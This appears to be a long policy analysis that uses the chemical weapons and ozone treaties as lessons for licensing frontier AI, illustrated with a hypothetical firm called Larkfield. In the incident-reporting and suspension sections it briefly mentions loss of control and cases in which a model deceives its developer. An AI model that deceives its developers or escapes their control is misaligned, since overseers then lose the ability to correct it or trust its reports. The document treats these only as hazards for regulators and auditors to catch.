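Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, including an undeclared one. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous. The inspectors and the host government then have up to 72 hours to negotiate what the team may see, and the visit can last 84 hours. No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. A request amounts to a public accusation, which may be why governments prefer other ways of raising suspicions.

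The negotiation is about managed access, in which agreed restrictions protect secrets while still letting inspectors check compliance. A company may cover equipment, switch off computers and put away documents. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must find another way to answer their questions about compliance. At a plant with a secret catalyst, for example, managers could hand over samples of the raw material and the finished product, but not of the mixture in between. The company can also ask inspectors to analyze samples on site and report only whether chemicals covered by the treaty are present.

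Routine visits to Schedule 2 plants follow similar restrictions. The government and the OPCW write these into an agreement for each site, with the owner's help. These agreements often don't cover research laboratories.

Under an annex on confidentiality, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and only staff who need a piece of information may see it. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A government can reject an inspector it doesn't trust, and the OPCW's director-general can lift the legal immunity of an inspector who leaks confidential information.

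### What the trial inspections taught

Countries had held more than 200 practice chemical weapons inspections by 1993. The first American one was in 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. The company put its preparation costs at $10,000, although real inspections with foreign staff would probably have cost more. The Defense Department estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for a large site with many secrets to protect, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that figure was probably too high.

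During the second inspection, at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, the company put the sensitive drawings and documents that inspectors would need again in a locked container that stayed at the plant.

The third tested how much a spy could learn. At a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana in 1990, one member of the team was a Monsanto engineer who didn't know the site and had orders to collect its secrets. The engineer learned enough from the equipment and records to save a competitor significant time and money. This was close to a worst case, because the engineer had two and a half days for spying, no other duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

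At the 1997 hearing, Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory described a more worrying test, in which samples from outside a rocket-propellant building revealed classified details of the ingredients and the process. Covering the equipment inside would not have prevented this. Bailey added that an inspector could smuggle a sample out in a device disguised as a pen. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that government escorts had procedures to restrict what the instruments showed. Bailey answered that these procedures would not help if inspectors could take samples secretly and analyse them elsewhere.

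Managed access reduces leaks but can't prevent them all. Still, inspectors added only a small risk to the large one companies already faced. In a 1992 survey, eight of eleven American chemical companies reported attempts to steal their secrets, and the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that bribing an employee is usually easier than planting an inspector.

### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

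American chemical companies had not always favoured disarmament. Some made chemical weapons during the First World War and afterwards successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later convinced the industry that military work was bad for its reputation.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected a treaty regardless and wanted to help write it. In 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to extend inspections to more plants. The draft focused on dual-use chemicals, which came mostly from Western factories, and wider inspections would spread the burden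 to competitors elsewhere.

By 1997, companies in countries that stayed out of the treaty also risked losing sales, because members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect. *Business backs the CWC* quotes a letter in which the association's president, Fred Webber, warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales.

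Smaller firms had less reason to be enthusiastic. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) claimed that up to 8,000 companies might face new reporting duties, most of them unaware of it. Former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that big companies cope well with regulation and that it helps keep small competitors out. But *Industry, business support CWC* reports that the main small-business federation didn't expect the treaty to affect its members and called claims that it opposed the treaty "100% incorrect". Rumsfeld was probably right about regulation in general, but the treaty's thresholds exempted most small firms.

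The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Congress did not pass the implementing law until 1998, and the government proposed detailed rules for companies in July 1999, in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999). The American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If every country reserved that power, challenge inspections would be largely ineffective.

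### The ozone treaty and its timetable

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded foam and cleaned circuit boards. The law review article *The Montreal Protocol* opens with an ordinary morning on which the narrator encounters them in the mattress, the carpet, the egg carton and the car. CFCs are not poisonous, and they last for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight releases their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

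The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each chemical by the damage it does:

controlled amount = tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential, added together

CFC-11 has an ozone-depleting potential of 1 and CFC-113 a potential of 0.8, so a country that makes 1,000 tonnes of each has a controlled amount of 1,800 tonnes. If it has to halve that to 900, it can halve production of both, or stop making CFC-11 and make 1,125 tonnes of CFC-113. This gives industry some freedom to keep the uses it finds hardest to replace.

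| Agreement | Limits on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level in 1989, 20% cut in 1993, 50% cut in 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, no production from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, no production from 1996 |
| Developing countries | Freeze in 1999, 50% cut by 2005, 85% by 2007, no production from 2010 |

Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, panels of scientists, economists and engineers, many of the engineers from industry, review the evidence at least every four years. A two-thirds vote of governments, including majorities of both developing and other countries, can then tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical does require ratification, and the new limits bind only the governments that ratify them.

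### Allowances and exemptions

The Montreal Protocol lets each government decide how to bring its companies within the limit. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, later praised this approach in testimony to Congress. The United States gave each producer and importer free allowances based on its business in 1986, and let companies trade them.

Suppose two companies each make 100 tonnes of CFCs and must halve their total, so each gets allowances for 50 tonnes. Cutting production costs the first company $1,000 a tonne and the second $5,000. If each cuts 50 tonnes, the combined cost is $300,000. If the first stops production and sells its allowances to the second, total production is the same but the combined cost falls to $100,000. Both companies gain if the allowances sell for between $1,000 and $5,000 a tonne. The American rules also cancelled 1 per cent of the allowances in each trade, so trading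 slightly reduced total production.

Allowances can make a limit profitable for producers. A producer that sells 100 million kilograms of a chemical at $1.10 per kilogram, and spends $1.00 per kilogram to make it, earns a profit of $10 million. If an industry-wide limit halves its output but raises the price to $2.00, its profit rises to $50 million. Congress expected windfalls of this kind and taxed CFCs, which recovered some of the money.

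The treaty also allows exemptions for essential uses. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and has no acceptable alternative that is technically and economically feasible. Governments apply for exemptions, the technical panel reviews each application, and the members decide. The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which some countries continued to fill with CFCs into the 2010s.

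Exemptions can undermine a ban if the test for granting them is too loose. When the Montreal Protocol's ban on the pesticide methyl bromide took effect in richer countries in 2005, members let the United States use up to about 37 per cent of its 1991 amount that year under a separate test for "critical" uses. The exemption was largely for farmers who said the alternatives cost too much.

### Trade measures and the fund

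From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban CFC exports to them as well. Members later stopped importing non-members' refrigerators and air conditioners if these contained CFCs. A non-member was exempt from the restrictions if it proved that it met the treaty's limits. These measures stopped producers from moving to a country without rules and selling back to members. They probably also influenced the decision of South Korea, a big exporter of appliances and cars, to join in 1992.

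Poorer countries had a fair complaint, because industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs. The London meeting therefore created a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. It has since provided more than $4 billion, including $150 million for China to close its CFC factories. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) notes that members rejected a requirement for companies to license their technology, and that this rejection protected DuPont's interests. Every UN member state has now joined the treaty.

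### Why DuPont changed its mind

In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but opposed limits in the meantime and said that CFC-related industries employed over 200,000 Americans. Consumer companies started to abandon CFC sprays in 1975, and the US government then banned most of them, while European producers carried on. Maxwell and Briscoe report that, as a result, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market and had too many factories, which held prices down for a decade.

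The pressure eased in the early 1980s as scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Then British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont said it had followed the science, and science did play a part, but European producers had access to similar evidence and resisted for longer. DuPont's 1988 decision came less than a week after an expert panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Earlier that month, however, the company had still denied that there was a "need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a statement quoted in the Greenpeace report *Du Pont*. It had also supported a treaty in 1986, before measurements tied chlorine to the Antarctic hole, though its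 own scientists had by then calculated that growing production would seriously damage the ozone layer.

Substitutes made the move away from CFCs possible but did not cause it. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, so they would find customers only if there were a rule against CFCs.

That gave DuPont a commercial reason to want a rule. It expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Smith (1998), a study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy from 1975 to 1995, also concludes that the company put its shareholders first. Some writers add that its CFC patents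 were running out, though DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this had no influence.

But the profits were uncertain. Rather than wait for DuPont's replacement, electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress also limited some of the new chemicals because they too damage the ozone layer, though less than the ones they replaced.

Fear of national rules best explains why DuPont moved in 1986 and why it wanted a treaty. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes how a 1977 law pushed American regulators to act while the science was still uncertain. By 1986 a DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobby group both thought strict American limits were inevitable. DuPont had already seen what happened when the United States acted alone, and a treaty would bind its European rivals as well. In 1987 a treaty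 was also likely to set a slower timetable than the one American regulators wanted. The hope of selling substitutes then made the limits acceptable to shareholders.

### What the phase-out cost, and who cheated

Switching away from CFCs cost less than forecast. The economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges reported in 1997 that the estimated cost of halving CFC use was $3.55 per kilogram in 1988. By 1993 the goal was to eliminate CFCs, yet the estimate had fallen to $2.45. Hodges also found that carmakers had predicted the switch would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car, but it added only $40 to $400.

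The $2.45 figure was still an estimate, and nobody kept full accounts of what every user spent. But the direction is consistent with what Maxwell and Briscoe describe. Forecasters tended to assume that users would switch to a more expensive chemical, but many users redesigned their products so that they needed no such chemical. CFCs were also a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so even an expensive replacement hardly changed its price.

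The worst known violation came after the CFC ban was complete. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Campaigners found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

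The Montreal Protocol eventually worked, but several years late, and only because scientists can measure CFC-11 in the air from another country. An illegal AI training run would use a lot of electricity but leave no comparable trace in the air.

### Would AI firms accept limits for the same reasons?

The chemical companies accepted limits when they had other products to sell, their rivals faced the same rules, their trade secrets had some protection, and they knew in advance when the limits would take effect.

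Whether an AI firm has something else to sell depends on the limit. A treaty against using AI to make biological weapons would resemble the chemical weapons treaty, because Larkfield earns nothing from such weapons. A licence requiring strong safeguards might even benefit the leading firms if smaller competitors couldn't build those safeguards, much as the new refrigerants benefited DuPont. A cap on training offers no replacement product. Larkfield could keep selling its existing models, perhaps at higher prices, but its investors have paid for growth that depends on better ones.

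Equal rules are possible within the United States but don't yet exist between the United States and China. Llerena expects AI developers to adopt safety measures more widely if they know their competitors are likely to do the same. This is consistent with the behaviour of DuPont, which supported the ozone treaty partly because American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. Trade measures could pressure countries outside an AI treaty, but only if members controlled something those countries needed, such as advanced chips.

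Secrets are harder to protect at an AI firm than in a chemical plant. Managed access works in a plant because inspectors only check whether a listed chemical is present. Nobody has a comparable list of what makes a model dangerous, so evaluators may need to see much more. The possible loss is also larger, since a thief who copies a model's parameters gets the whole product, while the Monsanto engineer learned only part of a process.

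Predictable dates are the easiest condition for a treaty to meet, but several AI proposals lack them. Amodei would let an agency extend the waiting period for new models, and one draft treaty would let an official change a training limit overnight. The dates in the ozone treaty also changed, but companies usually had years to prepare. AI changes too fast for reviews every four years, but a treaty could schedule more frequent reviews on fixed dates.

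AI firms also lack DuPont's fear of domestic regulation. An executive order has ruled out mandatory licensing in the United States, and Congress has passed none of the stricter bills before it. If it passed one, American AI firms would have the same reason DuPont had in 1986 to want a treaty that also bound their foreign rivals.

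## How would a licence for frontier AI work, step by step?

The bills before Congress differ on whether a frontier AI firm should need permission at all. One difference is what happens to Larkfield's finished model if the regulator does nothing. Under a true licence, the model stays off the market until an official approves it. Under an audit duty, Larkfield can sell the model but must let outsiders check its work. Under a power to block, Larkfield can sell the model until the government orders it to stop.

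Licensing is an old idea by AI standards. OpenAI called for it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A Senate bill described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria set under a Department of Energy programme. The current version is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported on 3 December 2026.

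| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Kind of rule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | True licence | Independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Compulsory standards and tests, with a power to block | Government evaluators inside the firm |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, revised since July | Audit duty, with a power to block | Private verifiers licensed by the government |
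| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October | Audit duty, with blocking only by court order | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| EU AI Act | In force | Duty to test, reduce risks and report, with a power to restrict or withdraw a model | The firm, and the European Commission if it chooses |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Duty to publish and report | The firm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Duty to publish and report | The firm |
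| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | The same, plus a yearly audit duty | An outside auditor |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills in Congress and the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Its big weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Larkfield could release and replace a model before then, although the government would get emergency powers almost at once.

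The FRONTIER Act also began as a bipartisan bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers nearly every stage of supervision in detail and bans a large developer from operating without a current registration. This registration falls short of a licence because the firm only has to pay a fee and name its owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no general power to refuse registration.

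The July text would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. An earlier draft would have done so for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of the three bills now in Congress would override stronger state laws, so Larkfield might have to satisfy a federal regulator and several states at once.

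### What triggers the licence?

The July FRONTIER text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. California uses the same threshold. The EU's is 10^25, and a firm must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting it. Larkfield's run, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is above both thresholds. If the firm trained on 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, it would use 9.9 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the American rules.

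Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, call such thresholds arbitrary because they measure computing power instead of risk. They want a licence for all frontier models, with safety standards limited at first to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. But if danger alone triggered the law, somebody would have to test every model to find out whether the law applied. It is probably better to use computing power to select models for testing, then use the test results to determine which need restrictions.

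Under the July text, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, which is an odd flaw because cheaper training would call for a lower one.

Lawmakers also have to choose which activity needs permission. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release. If the licence covered only release, Larkfield could use an unapproved model inside the company for months, including to build the next model, the use that worries Amodei most. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wants rules during development, before release and afterwards (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*). Earlier control leaves less freedom to innovate, because Larkfield's engineers would have to wait before trying the model on their own work.

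### Who judges the evidence?

Larkfield's application would describe the model and its intended uses, report tests for dangerous abilities, and explain how the firm protects the model's parameters from theft. Someone would then have to decide whether the application is good enough.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standard. In September, a coalition that includes ARI asked senators for the same thing and said that audits must be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). The July FRONTIER text leaves more to the verifiers. Each would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a government licence, and would then judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

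That standard is hard to apply. Suppose Larkfield's model would bring $100 billion in benefits and the worst accident would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the accident is below 1 per cent, since 1 per cent of $10 trillion is $100 billion. Nobody can currently tell a 0.5 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

Better tests would help, but many don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal law because its evaluations and audits depend on methods that nobody has developed. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* treats the same gap as a reason to license private verifiers. It says that the best independent testing comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which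 have to negotiate for access to models, and that a guaranteed market would bring them money and staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, also favours competition between verifiers.

Competition between evaluators could just as easily lower standards. Under the bill Anthropic circulated, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the AI firms could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. A firm could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

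The July FRONTIER text deals with part of this problem. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they can lose their licences if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. But Larkfield would still hire its own verifier. The regulator could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund. The text also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct, which weakens their reason to be careful.

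Government evaluators do not depend on AI firms for business, but an agency must recruit them from the same small pool of experts as the firms, on government salaries. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how badly checks can fail when an agency delegates them and lacks the knowledge to question them.

### How long should a decision take?

Larkfield's model will be ready on 28 May 2027. Suppose a better one replaces it a year later, and that it would earn the same amount every month until then. The cost of waiting is

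share of sales lost = length of review ÷ sales life

A six-month review takes half of the model's sales life, but it would take only about 4 per cent of a drug's twelve years of exclusive sales. A review period that drug companies tolerate could therefore make a frontier model hardly worth selling.

The design of the review changes the loss a good deal.

| Design | Full release | Income lost |
|---|---|---|
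| Six months, starting after training | 28 November | 50% |
| Rolling review, with half the work done during training | 28 August | 25% |
| Six months, with provisional sales to approved customers who bring in 40% of normal income | 28 November | 30% |
| A fixed deadline of 30 days | 27 June | 8% |

In a rolling review, the regulator starts reading documents and testing unfinished versions while training continues. The FDA already accepts some drug applications in parts. But a model can gain abilities late in training, or in the fine-tuning that follows, so the regulator would still have to test the finished version.

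A fixed deadline gives the firm certainty, but the law must specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Beier and MacCarthy would treat the model as approved after a set time, as in American merger review. Drug approval in the United States worked similarly before 1962. Under that rule, an overworked regulator could approve a dangerous model by accident, and Larkfield would gain by sending 50,000 pages of evidence in the last week. Automatic refusal would let officials stop a model without explaining why. A reasonable compromise would be automatic approval, with one extension if the regulator gives written reasons. Time spent waiting for the firm to answer the regulator's questions should not count towards the deadline.

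Provisional permission lets hospitals or security researchers use the model while the review continues. Their use also reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. Provisional permission works badly if one customer could cause a disaster, and officials may find it hard to withdraw a model once customers depend on it.

Size tiers wouldn't shorten Larkfield's wait, but they would spare smaller firms a full review and free the regulator's staff for the largest models.

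All these losses assume that the replacement arrives on schedule, and the 50 per cent loss arises only if a rival doesn't have to wait for a review. If every firm faced the same six-month review, the next model would also be six months late, and Larkfield's model would still sell for a full year. Larkfield would lose only from the one-off delay to its income, which would lower its value from $1,000 billion to about $945 billion. Users would still get every new model six months late.

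### Conditions and later changes

A regulator could approve a model with conditions, rather than approving it for everyone or refusing it. It could let Larkfield sell the model but restrict its biology functions to approved laboratories, or require the firm to watch for signs of hacking. This would keep most of the model's benefits, but someone would have to keep checking that the firm followed the conditions.

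The SAFE AI Act would allow much stronger conditions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could make firms specify and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing new models. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A licensing-style system would then regulate the pace of AI development, and officials would have a great deal of discretion.

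AI firms change their models after release far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Larkfield couldn't quickly repair a safety fault if every change needed a new review, but if no changes did, it could get approval for a less capable version and upgrade it later.

Under the July FRONTIER text, a substantial modification is a significant change in how a firm offers the model that calls for a new risk assessment, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its parameters. The firm must publish a new report before or when it makes the change, but it needn't wait for approval. A true licence could borrow from the FDA, which lets makers of AI medical devices get certain future changes approved in advance. Larkfield could then install a better safety filter immediately, but would have to submit new tools for running other software to the regulator first.

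### Reporting incidents

Under the July FRONTIER text, a firm would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If someone might soon die or suffer serious injury, the firm would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. California also has a 24-hour rule for such emergencies but otherwise allows 15 days. New York's limit will be 72 hours, and the EU requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay".

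A short deadline produces incomplete reports, which is why the July bill lets firms amend theirs. Fifteen days is too long if other firms use similar methods and could suffer the same failure. Whatever the deadline, a firm may be tempted to decide that an embarrassing event wasn't an incident. Employees are the best check on this, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

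The penalty for breaking the reporting rules is up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of the $20 billion in cash that investors expect from Larkfield. To avoid a fine of this size, the firm would hire a compliance team, but it probably wouldn't reveal something that could make it lose a whole model.

### Suspension and appeal

If Larkfield's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk after its release, the July FRONTIER text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. Such a risk broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

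Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 July. Larkfield has until 11 July to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show adequate evidence for its order. The provisional order lapses by 15 August unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. Larkfield can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but before that order is issued it can bring only constitutional claims against the provisional one. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

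Anthropic's draft would use a similar threshold for harm, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim reports that the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the firm, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

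Anthropic's approach protects firms from a mistaken or hostile official, but it is dangerously slow. Suppose Larkfield's model earns $2 billion a month, so a mistaken 45-day suspension costs $3 billion. Waiting for a court could allow an accident costing $10 trillion. Suspending first is then worthwhile if it would prevent an accident that had more than a 0.03 per cent chance of happening in those 45 days. This supports suspending the model quickly and holding a hearing soon afterwards.

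Anthropic has reason to fear a hostile official. Beier and MacCarthy call the export-control decision of June 2026 a "kill switch" and want Congress to limit that power. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the government for improvising with laws not written for frontier AI and for giving the firm no due process. In response, the July FRONTIER text makes its own procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still give a different reason, such as espionage, and use another law.

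Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has promised changes to the bill. Hashim adds that the promised changes cover the part on state laws, which Anthropic's head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

A suspension also has to work in practice. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a separate bill that would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that someone should test the shutdown procedure before an emergency. Larkfield's customers would also need warning, since a hospital that relied on the model could struggle if it lost access overnight.

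### When should a licence expire?

A permanent licence saves paperwork, but it stays in force even when the regulator's assessment is out of date. Users may discover how to get around a model's safeguards, or connect it to tools that didn't exist when the regulator tested it. If licences expired after a year, the regulator could reassess each model before renewing its licence. But for many frontier models, the firm would have a replacement ready by then and might not bother to renew.

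It therefore makes sense to license the firm as well as each model, much as aviation regulators approve both airlines and aircraft. The firm's licence would cover its security, staff and safety procedures, and the regulator could renew it every year or two. Reviews of individual models could then be shorter. The July FRONTIER text partly follows this approach by requiring verifiers to report on the largest firms at least every six months, whether or not the firms have released anything.

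Renewals can easily become a formality. If the regulator never refuses one, expiry dates create work without making anyone safer.

### Would a licence protect the largest firms?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a practice economists call regulatory capture. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) accuses Anthropic of this, arguing that it publicises the dangers of AI and then asks for rules that only a few firms can afford.

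Licence costs do weigh more heavily on small firms. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of Larkfield's cash flow but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $40 million. The studies of medical devices and apps described earlier also found that more firms enter a market when its rules are lighter.

Most AI start-ups wouldn't need a licence, however, because they build products on other firms' models. For those that train their own, the price of chips is a much bigger obstacle. The 40,000 chips for Larkfield's run cost about $1.25 billion, and $20 million is less than 2 per cent of that.

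High thresholds would exempt most of the rest. Under the July FRONTIER text, the yearly audit applies only to firms with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Assessment by a licensed verifier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a firm must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a well-funded laboratory could spend $10 billion on a dangerous model and avoid the audit because it had nothing to sell yet. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders. Applying the rules to firms that meet either threshold would close this gap but bring in more firms.

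Cheaper training will make the choice harder. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, after three years a newcomer could match Larkfield's model with a twenty-seventh of the computation, using chips worth about $46 million. A compliance bill of $20 million would then be a serious barrier. The newcomer's training run would also be well below 10^26 operations, so the rules wouldn't cover it unless lawmakers lowered the threshold. A regulator that wants to keep covering equally dangerous models will eventually have to license small firms, and should make licences affordable for them.

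Fees can help with this. Suppose a regulator needs $200 million a year and the firms it covers have combined revenue of $200 billion. A fee of 0.1 per cent of revenue would cost a firm with $60 billion in revenue $60 million, and one with $100 million only $100,000. If ten firms split the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. But fees based on revenue make the regulator dependent on the largest firms, so Congress should set the regulator's budget separately from what it collects.

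Public laboratories could also test small firms' models for free, but they would need enough staff to avoid a queue. If officials can review 20 models a year and firms submit 30, ten will be waiting at the end of the first year, and the next applicant will wait six months for its review to start. The delay would hurt a small firm with one product most because, unlike Larkfield, it would have no older models to sell in the meantime.

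### Who influences the rules?

Trent reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and quotes David Sacks, a critic of the company, accusing it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But Anthropic's leaked bill doesn't fit this charge very well. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would ask for expensive tests by licensed auditors, whereas Anthropic proposed letting evaluators certify themselves and requiring the government to go to court. Hashim and Mowshowitz think Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from the government.

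The leaked bill suggests a different kind of capture, in which large firms obtain rules that are too weak and displace stricter state laws. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But support from large firms doesn't prove that a rule is weak or unfair. According to Beier and MacCarthy, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law.

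An independent regulator would be the best protection against both kinds of capture. Its leaders could serve fixed terms, publish reasons for their decisions and wait several years before working for a firm they had supervised. All three bills in Congress fall short because they put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. The July FRONTIER text gives the final decision on emergency orders to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear regulator showed that even a separate commission might not be independent of the White House.

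### Models that anyone can download

Licensing is hardest to apply to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. Suspension, incident reports and limits on customers all depend on the developer controlling the model. If Larkfield published its model's parameters and then discovered a danger, it couldn't recall the copies. Users can also remove many safeguards with a little extra training.

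An exemption for open models would defeat the purpose of the licence, because a firm could avoid most of its conditions by giving its model away. A complete ban on open models would harm researchers and small companies that can't afford to build or rent a frontier model. It would also remove a source of cheap competition, which is the strongest form of the argument that licensing serves established firms.

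A better approach would be for the regulator to modify an open model as its worst user might, by removing the safeguards and training it further on dangerous material, and then test what it could do. If it still gave little help with weapons or hacking, the firm could publish it. If the results were worrying, the firm could sell supervised access first and publish the parameters a year or two later, once defenders had had time to prepare. Publication would still be irreversible, so the regulator would have to be more confident about an open model than about one that Larkfield could switch off.

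### When rivals agree to slow down

Trent also complains that firms coordinating the pace of AI would be "a cartel with a chaplain". The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. If Larkfield and its rivals privately agreed to release no new models for six months, customers could argue that they had missed out on better products and paid more for old ones.

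Governments have challenged similar agreements before. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence similar to the one AI firms would have for slowing down. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

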